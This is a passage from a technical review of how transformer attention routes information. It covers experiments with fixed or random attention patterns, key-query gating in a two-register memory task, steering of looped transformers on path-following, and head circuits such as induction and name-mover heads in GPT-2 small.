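| Patterns from a fixed passage | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| No mixing between positions | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0.0% |

Fixed patterns lower scores on the seven tests only slightly, but the ordinary model is itself only 12 points above the 39.9% that guessing would score. The model with patterns from random vectors keeps about two thirds of that margin. Perplexity doubles on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy falls almost to zero on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage from its wider context. These results count against the explanation that word prediction suffered in the earlier experiment merely because pretrained models adapt badly.

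*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of freezing. The "Frozen-QK" model keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values, but its attention patterns still vary with the prompt. The "MixiT" model mixes positions with a fixed matrix of random numbers. In both models, the embeddings, value matrices and MLP layers learn as usual.

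| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Retrieving a value from the prompt | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Log perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

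The tasks in the first three rows do not need an attention pattern that depends on the content. Every number has ten digits, so the two digits to add are always in the same places. All the bracket sequences have 40 characters. For reviews, Dong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends largely on the words taken together, and a fixed mixture preserves that information.

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give the value paired with it. If test prompts contain anywhere from 1 to 30 pairs, as training prompts do, picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT's accuracy of 11.2% is no better than guessing. Frozen-QK almost solves the task, and Dong and colleagues found that it had formed an induction head to do so.

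The result is very different for associations learned in training. Dong and colleagues trained small versions of the models to memorise about 262,000 random key-value pairs, more than the frozen designs could fully store. Frozen-QK reached 69% accuracy and MixiT 67%, so accuracy was almost the same with a fixed attention pattern as with only the query and key matrices frozen. Freezing the MLP layers instead brought accuracy down to 19%. A model can store such pairs in its weights and use the same lookup for every prompt, which it can't do for pairs that first appear in the prompt.

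### Why recall needs patterns that follow the prompt

The prompts "A 4 B 3 A" and "B 3 A 4 A" both have five tokens and end with the same query, and the right answer to both is 4. The answer is at position 2 in the first prompt and position 4 in the second. A fixed pattern gives position 5 the same attention weights in both cases, so if it concentrates on position 2, it fetches 4 from the first prompt and 3 from the second. An ordinary head can compare the query with each key and shift its weight to the matching pair. Because the head copies a value in both prompts and only the source changes, recall is unusually direct evidence for information routing.

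The other drops in score are harder to interpret. Fixing the patterns also stops a head from moving its attention weight to an almost empty position on some prompts, and from joining other heads in a prompt-specific mixture of OV matrices. A lower score on MNLI could come from losing any of these abilities.

Dong and colleagues explain MixiT's failure by noting that an attention layer with a fixed pattern is linear in its input, whereas finding a match is not. They also prove that a single Frozen-QK attention layer with an MLP layer can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded range of inputs, given enough heads. But the linearity of fixed mixing doesn't rule out recall by a whole network, because the MLP layers are nonlinear. The mixing could carry every pair to the last position, where an MLP layer could select the right one. The vector at that position would then need room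 for all the pairs, and more of it for longer prompts.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured this drawback in models that use convolutions. A convolution weights each earlier position by how far back it is, with the same learned weights for every text. Popular versions also multiply the result by a gate computed from the input. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences that required looking up many keys at varying distances. The attention model solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 entries. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens.

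They then computed the distance between matching keys in each sequence and replaced the fixed filter with one that peaks at that distance. The required vector size became nearly constant. The new filter uses no softmax and no ordinary attention head, so the model needed mixing that depends on the prompt, but not necessarily standard attention.

The difference also appears in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues trained models on the Pile, a large text collection, and separated out the tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text but uncommon in training. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, "Rice" is such a token when it follows "Tim" again. These recall tokens make up 6.4% of the total. The table gives perplexities for models of about 360 million parameters. BaseConv is their own simple gated convolution, and the last three versions listed each have three added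 attention layers.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |
| Hyena, a gated convolution | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| … with attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| … with attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| … with attention everywhere | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

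The attention model predicts recall tokens far better than other tokens. The convolution without gates, the closest of these models to purely fixed mixing, predicts them no better than other tokens. Recall tokens account for about 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention, but only about 40% of the gap for convolutions without gates. Purely fixed mixing therefore weakens more than a language model's recall. Increasing a model's size doesn't easily make up for weak recall. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

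Attention patterns need to depend on the prompt here, but that isn't always enough. Xue and colleagues trained another model that computed the queries and keys in every layer directly from the word embeddings. Its patterns changed with the text, yet its perplexity on WikiText was 79.9 and its accuracy on LAMBADA was 3.3%, not far from the models with fixed patterns. This is probably because its heads could not become induction heads, whose keys have to include an earlier head's output.

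Sparse attention lets each position read from only a few others. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) reports that when the content did not determine which positions could be read, sparse models failed to reach 95% accuracy on two tasks, even on their training data. One of these tasks involves nested operations on lists. When the content did determine the positions, sparse models matched or beat models with full attention on new examples. Both designs were sparse, so the harm came from ignoring the content.

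### How much prompt-dependent attention is enough

Keeping ordinary attention in some layers recovers most of the lost performance. Xue and colleagues alternated ordinary layers with layers whose attention patterns came from random vectors. Perplexity fell from 84.8 to 39.3, compared with 38.1 for the ordinary model, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 1.3% to 22.0%. Perplexity stayed around 40 even when only every fourth layer was ordinary. Accuracy on LAMBADA was zero when only the last layer had ordinary attention.

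The fixed layers in these hybrids may still contribute to performance. When Xue and colleagues deleted them from a trained hybrid, the model did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because deleting half the layers of almost any network without retraining would disrupt it.

In Arora and colleagues' hybrids, three added attention layers did not help with recall tokens when they acted at random positions, but closed most of the gap when they acted at tokens that had occurred earlier. This suggests that a language model needs prompt-dependent patterns at a limited number of positions, which vary with the text.

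Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, fixed only the heads whose attention patterns varied least. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, paused halfway, and measured how much each head's pattern varied across 32 texts. They then set each selected head to its average pattern and resumed training, with the value and output matrices still learning. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing half raised it by 2.5%. In a model with one billion parameters, the increases were 0.5% and 2.0%.

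A simple formula describes these averages almost perfectly. The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

where α is a preference for certain absolute positions, such as the first token, and ρ is a preference for certain distances. Using this formula in place of the full average changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

Fixing the least variable half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while fixing a randomly chosen half raised it by 3.6%. Removing the least variable half altogether raised it by 3.0%, so their fixed mixing still helped. These heads were mostly in earlier layers and spread their attention widely, so their patterns changed little from text to text.

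### When the model can adapt

A model trained without a mechanism may learn another way to do the same job. Its success shows that the task doesn't require the mechanism, but an ordinary model may still use it. Li and colleagues found that perplexity rose by about 0.7% when they fixed the attention patterns in a quarter of the heads at some point between 25% and 60% of the way through training, but by 8.2% when they waited until training had ended. The finished model was relying on variation in those heads, even though they were the least variable, while a model with enough training left could learn to do without it.

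MixiT improved on addition and bracket matching when Dong and colleagues gave it more heads, each with its own random mixture. They suggest that the MLP layers then have more mixtures to select from, depending on the input. If so, the MLP layers do some of the selection that attention would otherwise have done.

Averaging the attention patterns of a trained model avoids this kind of relearning, but some of the drop in performance may come only from disrupting the model, as with ablation. Hassid and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a lower bound on what a good model could achieve without attention that varies with the input. The classifier they train can also make up for some of the damage, which would hide part of the model's dependence on such attention.

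Fixing some heads can help with recall. Li and colleagues continued training several versions of their small model on prompts with 8 key-value pairs, then tested them on prompts of the same length with 64 pairs. The version with a quarter of its heads fixed scored 54.4%, while ordinary attention and two versions with heads removed scored between 26% and 29%. This doesn't conflict with MixiT's failure, because three quarters of the heads could still match keys to queries. Fixing the heads of an ordinary model after it had learned the task did not bring the same consistent gain.

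## Small models trained on memory and path-following tasks

A model with fixed attention patterns can recall hardly anything from its prompt. To learn how trained models use patterns that vary, two groups changed where the heads attend in models trained on narrow tasks. One task requires the model to store some symbols and ignore others. The other requires it to follow a chain of links for one step or two, which comes closer to testing whether attention selects which computation the model performs.

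### A memory task with two registers

Many neuroscientists describe human working memory, the information a person holds in mind during a task, in terms of gates. An input gate determines whether a new item enters memory and where it goes. An output gate determines which stored item the person uses next. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes the reference-back task, a test for people that separates these gates from the other demands of ordinary memory tests.

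Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, turned this test into text for a transformer. ("Frontostriatal" refers to the brain circuits that neuroscientists associate with these gates.) Each step names an instruction, one of two registers and a symbol. The model has to say whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one, and if it is "ignore", nothing changes. In their example, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

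| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | 5 | different | 5 and 3 |
| 2 | store | 1 | 3 | same | 5 and 3 |
| 3 | ignore | 1 | 4 | different | 5 and 3 |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | 5 | same | 5 and 3 |

To answer at step 4, the model has to go back to step 1, when a "store" last put something into register 0. The best shortcut Traylor and colleagues tried answers "same" whenever the sequence contains a "store" with the same register and symbol, even if another symbol has since replaced it. This shortcut is right 80% of the time.

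Their model has two layers with two heads each and no MLP layers or layer normalisation, so its attention patterns are its only nonlinear part. They trained it on 100,000 sequences with ten answers each. The version they chose to study made no mistakes on 1,000 new sequences.

### Keys and queries as gates

First-layer heads gather each step's instruction, register and symbol into the vector at the symbol's position. Second-layer heads then read from these positions, giving 86.8% of their attention to "store" steps and 0.4% to "ignore" steps. When the model is about to answer, steps with the correct register receive 92.5% of the attention and steps with the other register receive 3.3%.

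To test whether these weights matter, Traylor and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that limits where the copied activation goes. They changed one word of the prompt, ran the model on the altered version, and copied the output of the first-layer heads into the original run. They fed this output only into the second layer's keys at one step or its query at the current position. The second layer's values stayed the same, so the edit could change which positions its heads attended to but not the information available at those positions.

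| Change in the altered prompt | Part that received the copy | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| "store" becomes "ignore" in the step that set the register | keys of that step | moves away from that step |
| that step names the other register | keys of that step | moves away from that step |
| an older step names the other register | keys of the older step | none |
| the current step names the other register | current query | moves to the step that last set the other register |

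In the table above, changing "store" to "ignore" in step 1 would leave symbol 4 in register 0, so the correct answer at step 4 would become "different". When Traylor and colleagues made edits like this by changing only the keys, attention moved away from the edited step in every case and the model gave the correct answer for the altered prompt. Edits to the query also worked every time. For example, if the query at step 4 is changed to register 1, the heads read symbol 3 from step 2 and the model compares 5 with 3.

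Traylor and colleagues therefore describe the keys as input gates and the queries as output gates. The keys determine which steps a later position can read, and the query determines which of those it reads. No edit to the query made the model read an "ignore" step.

This is strong evidence for information routing but not for head gating, because when one of these gates closes, the attention moves to another step. A symbol that the model ignores also stays in the residual stream, where the second-layer heads don't read it, whereas a human input gate is supposed to keep an item out of memory.

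The experiments also explain only how the model finds the stored symbol, not how it then compares that symbol with the current one. If the attention patterns did not depend on those two symbols, the score for "same" would be the sum of an amount for the current symbol and an amount for the stored one. The matching pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) would then have the same total score as the mismatched pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3), so the model could not score both matches above both mismatches. Some attention weights must therefore also depend on the symbols. Traylor and colleagues found that changing the current symbol had no effect through the query, but they copied only what the first-layer heads had written, so the symbol's own embedding could still affect the query directly.

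### How reliably training produces these gates

The perfect scores on these edits come from one chosen model. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more from different random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models passed both the key test and the query test completely before they were halfway through training. Many of the imperfect models failed, with scores as low as 49% on the edits. A model can therefore get at least 94% of the answers right without gates that work this way, perhaps by relying on a less dependable rule.

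*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the study, reports that the gates developed only when the training task rewarded them. It added tasks in which each register has its own set of symbols. If symbols 1 to 5 occur only with register 0, for example, the symbol is enough to identify the register, and a model can succeed without keeping symbol and register separate. Models that developed the gates handled unfamiliar inputs better and could keep track of more items.

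### The objection that attention has no separate gate

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) relies on brain models in which circuits in the basal ganglia control when circuits in the frontal cortex update their contents. Seol argues that ordinary attention has "no separable equivalent of this gate" because it ranks positions and retrieves information from them in a single operation, leaving no independent control circuit that could withhold or release what a memory holds. Seol proposes building a dedicated gating module and connecting it to the transformer. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it does not cite the study by Traylor and colleagues.

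Seol is right that no part of the attention formula exists only to open and close access, and that nothing in it responds to reward while the model runs. The softmax also prevents a head from blocking access to everything at once. But access can be separated from content in another sense, because the QK circuit is separate from the OV circuit. Traylor and colleagues blocked access to a stored symbol by changing the keys without changing the values.

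The control tasks support a weaker version of the objection. Soni and colleagues found gates only in the tasks where they were useful. If attention were a gate by design, gates should have developed in every training task. Ordinary attention can learn to control access in this way, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The same layers used many times

The memory task always requires the same procedure, finding a stored symbol and comparing it, so it can't show whether attention selects between different operations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used a task in which the same weights sometimes have to perform different operations.

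The models here are looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. An ordinary transformer can keep one operation in layer 5 and another in layer 12. A looped transformer uses the same weights in every loop, so if two loops do different things, the difference must come from the vectors entering the block.

The task is to follow links in a graph of ten nodes. Every node links to exactly one node, and exactly one node links to it. The prompt lists the ten links and gives a starting node and the number of steps to take. With the links A → B, B → C and C → D, three steps from A lead to D. Because each prompt has its own graph, the model can't answer from links memorised in training.

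Wu and colleagues trained models with a two-layer block that ran either six or eight times. They rewarded only the final answer, then used the model's output layer to see which node it would have named after each loop. Some of the eight-loop models advanced mainly one node per loop, while others advanced two and then stayed at the answer. The six-loop models had to advance more than one node in some loops to finish eight steps. These readings show which node the model would have named, but not how the block reached it.

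### Steering a frozen block

Wu and colleagues then tried to control how far a single loop advances. They froze the block, which we can call F, and trained a linear map J to adjust the vectors that enter it:

new state = F(J(old state))

J handles each position separately, so it can't follow a link by itself. It can only change the vectors so that F processes them differently.

After a six-loop model solved an eight-step problem, they ran the block once more. They trained one version of J to make this extra loop output the next node, and another to make it output the node after that. On graphs not used to train either the model or J, the one-step version succeeded in 99.6% of cases and the two-step version in 98.2%. Without J, the extra loop moved on by one node in 48.2% of cases.

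The same frozen weights can therefore advance by one link or two, depending on a linear change to their input. But J might have added an ability instead of selecting one the block already had. To check, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models that started from the same weights and saw the same data. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, while the other also had to name the next node along the path after every loop. Wu and colleagues then trained new versions of J for each model.

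| What the model learned from | Accuracy for one step with J | Accuracy for two steps with J |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| The correct node after every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

Models trained on single steps were hard to steer into taking double steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that J selects computations the block has already learned. The difference supports their conclusion, but a more flexible map might have succeeded where J failed.

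The control also weakens with repeated use. In the model studied most closely, applying the one-step map twice in a row gave the right node in 93.6% of cases. After eight applications, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten nodes.

### Copying the pattern or the output

These results concern the whole block. To find out what attention contributes, Wu and colleagues compared patching a head's attention pattern with patching its entire output.

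Suppose run 1 has reached node C, and its graph contains the link C → D. Run 2 has reached node A, and its graph contains A → B and C → E. Both runs use the one-step map, so run 1 outputs D and run 2 outputs B. The links from A appear in the same position in both prompts, and so do the links from C.

In a simplified example, a head in run 2 reads only the links from A and C, and its attention weights are zeros and ones. In run 2, its attention pattern is (1, 0) and its values represent B and E, in that order. The pattern from run 1 is (0, 1).

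| What run 2 uses | Calculation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pattern and values | 1 × B + 0 × E | B |
| Pattern from run 1, its own values | 0 × B + 1 × E | E |
| Head output from run 1 | D, copied whole | D |

Neither run answers E without intervention. If copying run 1's attention pattern into the other run produces E, the copy must have changed which link the head reads without transferring the destination that run 1 found there. Copying the head's output should transfer that destination too.

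Wu and colleagues tested this on three six-loop models by copying either the attention pattern or the output of one second-layer head from one run into another, at the position where the model answers. They counted only cases in which both runs had worked correctly before the change. Copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output produced D in 80.9%.

The researchers repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. The prompts describe ten people passing on a letter, in sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and the model has to name who has the letter after eight steps. The researchers replaced the attention patterns or outputs of 16 heads in the last of the model's four loops.

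| Change to run 2 of Ouro | Answered B | Answered E | Answered D | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patterns of the 16 heads | 37 | 182 | 0 | 37 |
| Outputs of the 16 heads | 5 | 7 | 240 | 4 |
| Patterns of 16 other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Copying the patterns gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of the 256 cases and never produced D. Together with the graph results, this is very direct evidence that attention routes information. It isn't evidence that attention selects computations, because the model still reads the destination of a link and only the link has changed.

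Wu and colleagues also tested whether later parts of the model use these heads' outputs. They replaced the queries in the original run with those from a run on the same graph with a different starting node, which caused errors. In the graph models, restoring the selected head's original output repaired 74.0% of the errors, while restoring another head's output repaired 0.5%. In Ouro, restoring the outputs of the 16 selected heads repaired all 249 errors, while restoring those of 16 other heads repaired none.

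### How much of the steering the patterns carry

If J works by changing where the heads attend, copying the attention patterns from a run with J into a run without it should have much the same effect as J. Wu and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without J and swapped the attention patterns between the two runs, while each run kept its own values. In the graph models, they swapped the patterns of all four second-layer heads at the answer position.

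| Run | Graph models, one more step | Ouro, eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without J | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Without J, with steered patterns | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| With J | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |
| With J, with unsteered patterns | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |

In the graph models, J raises accuracy by 60.5 percentage points, and the attention patterns alone account for 22.4 points, a little over a third. J also changes the values and the rest of the residual stream, so some of its effect must come through those changes. Results differed across the three models. In one, the steered patterns raised accuracy from 68.3% to 93.8%, and a single head's pattern alone raised it to 89.4%.

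In Ouro, copying the attention patterns reproduced almost the entire effect. Copying only the steered values gave no correct answers, and neither did copying patterns from an earlier loop, other heads or an unrelated graph.

The Ouro result has a simpler explanation than a switch that turns on eight-step reasoning. The researchers copied the steered run's attention patterns in the last loop, by which time that run had probably worked out who would hold the letter after seven steps. Its attention pattern could then point to the sentence about that person's handover. The unsteered run would only have to read the recipient's name from that sentence, without working out the first seven steps. This would also explain why patterns from an unrelated graph failed, since they would point to the wrong sentence.

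Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Ouro on requests for one to four steps, then froze it and trained J on requests for one to eight. They chose the 16 heads using separate examples, which guards against picking heads that did well on the test by chance. But they tested only one fine-tuned model, so the result may not hold for other fine-tuned models or for the original Ouro.

### Switching between one step and two

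The experiment that comes closest to computation selection used the one-step and two-step maps on the same prompt. Both runs started from the same state with the same frozen weights. Wu and colleagues then swapped the attention patterns of all second-layer heads between the runs, again keeping each run's own values.

When the one-step run was given attention patterns from the two-step run, it produced the two-step answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. Giving the two-step run patterns from the one-step run raised the rate of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models. In the study's first model, the rates after the swap were 45.4% and 60.9%, respectively.

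Wu and colleagues say that attention carries the choice between "advance once" and "advance twice". One could describe these as two operations, but a head that copies destinations can give either answer by attending to a different link, while its OV circuit does the same thing both times. Suppose the graph contains A → B and B → C, and the model is at A. The one-step answer, B, is the destination in A's link, and the two-step answer, C, is the destination in B's link.

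The patch's location makes this explanation more likely. The second layer of the extra loop is the last place where the model can read from another position before it answers. By then, the two-step run may already have found B's link, so copying its pattern would pass on the result of that search.

A stricter test would copy the two-step pattern into a run on a different graph. If the pattern selects an operation, the model should advance two steps in the receiving graph. If the pattern only points to a link, the model should output that link's destination in the receiving graph. Wu and colleagues' earlier test with nodes A to E copied patterns between graphs, but only with the one-step map. The model usually output the destination of the link that the pattern pointed to.

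The switching experiment doesn't entirely rule out that the attention layer selects between operations. Because the researchers swapped the patterns of all four heads, they may also have changed which OV matrices acted on a link, as in the hypernetwork account of Schug and colleagues. Repeating the swap one head at a time would help separate the two explanations.

The case for selection is stronger for the block as a whole, since changing its input changes whether it advances by one link or two. But as with adding and subtracting, we could describe this as one function with an extra input. Either way, the state that enters the block determines how far it advances, partly through attention.

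Wu and colleagues began with a graph model whose intermediate answers advanced sometimes by one node and sometimes by two, and they chose the other two models because their answers did the same. They made this choice before testing the attention patterns, but the three models are still not a random sample, and a model that always advances by one node might respond differently.

It is also unclear how much attention changes between loops without steering. *FlashLoop* (2026), which describes a way to save computation in looped transformers, compares the attention patterns of Ouro-1.4B, a smaller model in the same family, across four loops on one mathematics problem. Within each layer, the positions that drew the most attention stayed much the same from loop to loop. However, this is a single prompt, and the overall pattern can look stable even if the position that produces the answer attends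 to a different position in a later loop.

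## Heads that steer other heads in language models

In the memory model that Traylor and colleagues trained, first-layer heads controlled where second-layer heads attended. Similar arrangements occur in language models trained on ordinary text, from GPT-2 small to Llama models with 70 billion parameters or more. An earlier head writes to the residual stream, and a later head computes its queries or keys from what was written, which changes where the later head attends. Most studies of these arrangements support information routing, but a study of heads that filter lists comes closer to supporting computation selection.

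### Induction heads

When a piece of text repeats, an induction head helps the model continue it as before. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a two-layer model without MLP layers. Suppose the model reads "blue lamp tree blue". A first-layer head, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from the result, so each key reflects the preceding token:

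| Position | Token | Preceding token, used in the key | Matches the query "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | blue | yes |
| 3 | tree | lamp | no |
| 4 | blue | tree | no |

The query at position 4 represents the current token, "blue", and matches the key at position 2. The induction head therefore attends to "lamp" and raises its logit. If we changed the first word to "green", the key at position 2 would no longer match, and the head would stop attending to "lamp" even though that word is still there. When nothing matches, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

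To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the previous repetition. The weights also fit the account. In every induction head, the QK circuit (by way of the previous-token head) favoured matching tokens, and the OV circuit favoured copying. They later corrected an error in their measure of how strongly heads affect one another. After the correction, the link to the previous-token head remained, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens.

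A follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argues more broadly that these heads play a major role in large models' general ability to learn from the prompt, not only in literal copying. Ablations support a narrower version of this claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict synthetic token sequences. When the outputs of all induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. The models therefore needed their induction heads for this task, but ablating a head can't show what steers it.

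Training seems to produce this arrangement easily. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a simplified transformer whose parameters stayed within a 19-dimensional space during training. Only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the prompt's length.

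An induction head performs the same copying operation on every prompt, and the previous-token head affects only where the induction head copies from. This is information routing in which one head controls another.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads. They studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The logit for "Mary" was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

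The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads. These are its main steps in the example sentence:

| Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | the identity of the preceding token |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the location of the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the location of the first "John" |
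| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | information that turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |

The S stands for "subject", which is John in this sentence. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads predicting the next token, but in this circuit later heads use the induction heads' output to locate a repeated name.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Three name movers had the largest positive effect on it, and their attention to the correct name averaged 59%. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to names in the prompts. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

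The researchers then used path patching, which Traylor and colleagues later applied to their memory model, to find out why the name movers attend to Mary. They took each earlier head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and passed it only into the name movers' queries. For four heads in layers 7 and 8, this clearly lowered the score of "Mary" relative to "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend less to Mary and more to the first John. These four, called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers by changing their queries.

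Wang and colleagues then separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' output: which name is repeated, and where its first occurrence is. They replaced the output with versions in which one or both were wrong. The table gives the correct name's logit minus the other name's:

| Information about the name | Correct location | Location of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
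| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The prompt is the same in every case. When only the location is wrong, the model prefers "John". When both the location and the name are wrong, it prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", and the name movers attend to "John" and copy it. A wrong location lowers the difference by 4.54, and a wrong name lowers it by 1.78.

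The location comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their output with output from sentences where the first name was elsewhere had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly, compared with less than 8% for output from sentences with a different name in the same place. Adding text at the start of the sentence changed nothing, so the heads seem to pass on a relative location, such as the distance between the two Johns. Wang and colleagues compare this to a pointer, a programming term for a value that gives the location of information instead of the information itself.

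This is the most direct evidence from these language models that specific heads control where other heads attend. It supports the view that attention routes information, because the name movers copy a name whether or not the S-inhibition heads steer them correctly. It doesn't show that attention does the whole task. The model failed when the researchers ablated every MLP layer after the first, though ablating any single one of those layers did little harm.

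### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues next ablated all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads supplied the answer instead, and the researchers selected eight of these as "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names equally or mainly to John. The model also has two "negative" name movers, which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. After the ablation they lowered it less, and one began to raise it.

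Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backup comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Compensation is a smaller problem for the steering experiments. Patching the S-inhibition heads reversed the answer, probably because the backup heads use the same information and were misdirected too.

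The backup heads contributed little before the ablation and much more after it. This does not count as head gating, because the researchers caused the change by removing other heads, whereas head gating requires the prompt to cause it.

Compensation also makes it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and kept 87% of the logit difference. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, reasoning that performance should drop equally in both if the circuit contains everything relevant. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing something that the full model can use.

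### The same circuit on changed prompts

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, with names, places and objects drawn from short lists. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average, they computed the average separately for each template, so the average still carried information about that template's grammar. The 87% figure applies under these conditions and might be lower if the circuit also had to work out the grammar.

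Wang and colleagues tested the account on prompts designed to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by attending less to repeated names, repeating Mary should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. As a control, they inserted a sentence that mentioned John instead.

| Prompt | Logit difference | "John" scored above "Mary" |
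|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

As predicted, repeating Mary caused many more errors and repeating John did not. But the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of the prompts that repeated Mary, even though a rule that discards every repeated name would leave no name to choose. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second Mary as well as the second John, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happened. The circuit explains why the model makes more errors on these prompts, but not how it usually gets them right.

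Some of the heads behave the same way on inputs very different from the original sentences. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the two previous-token heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. The two induction heads ranked in the top five for induction, and the two main duplicate-token heads ranked in the top three for finding repeated tokens. A third, weaker duplicate-token head did not find repeats among random tokens, but it did find repeated names in ordinary web text.

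There is less evidence that the whole circuit carries over. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, Wang and colleagues again found that few heads directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even the success rate in GPT-2 small depends on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own set of these sentences. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count every sentence where "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if a third word scores higher than both, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

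### Pointers in stories about beliefs

Larger models seem to use pointers too. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories about what people know. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person has not seen it filled. Each experiment used 80 cases drawn from stories that the model answered correctly.

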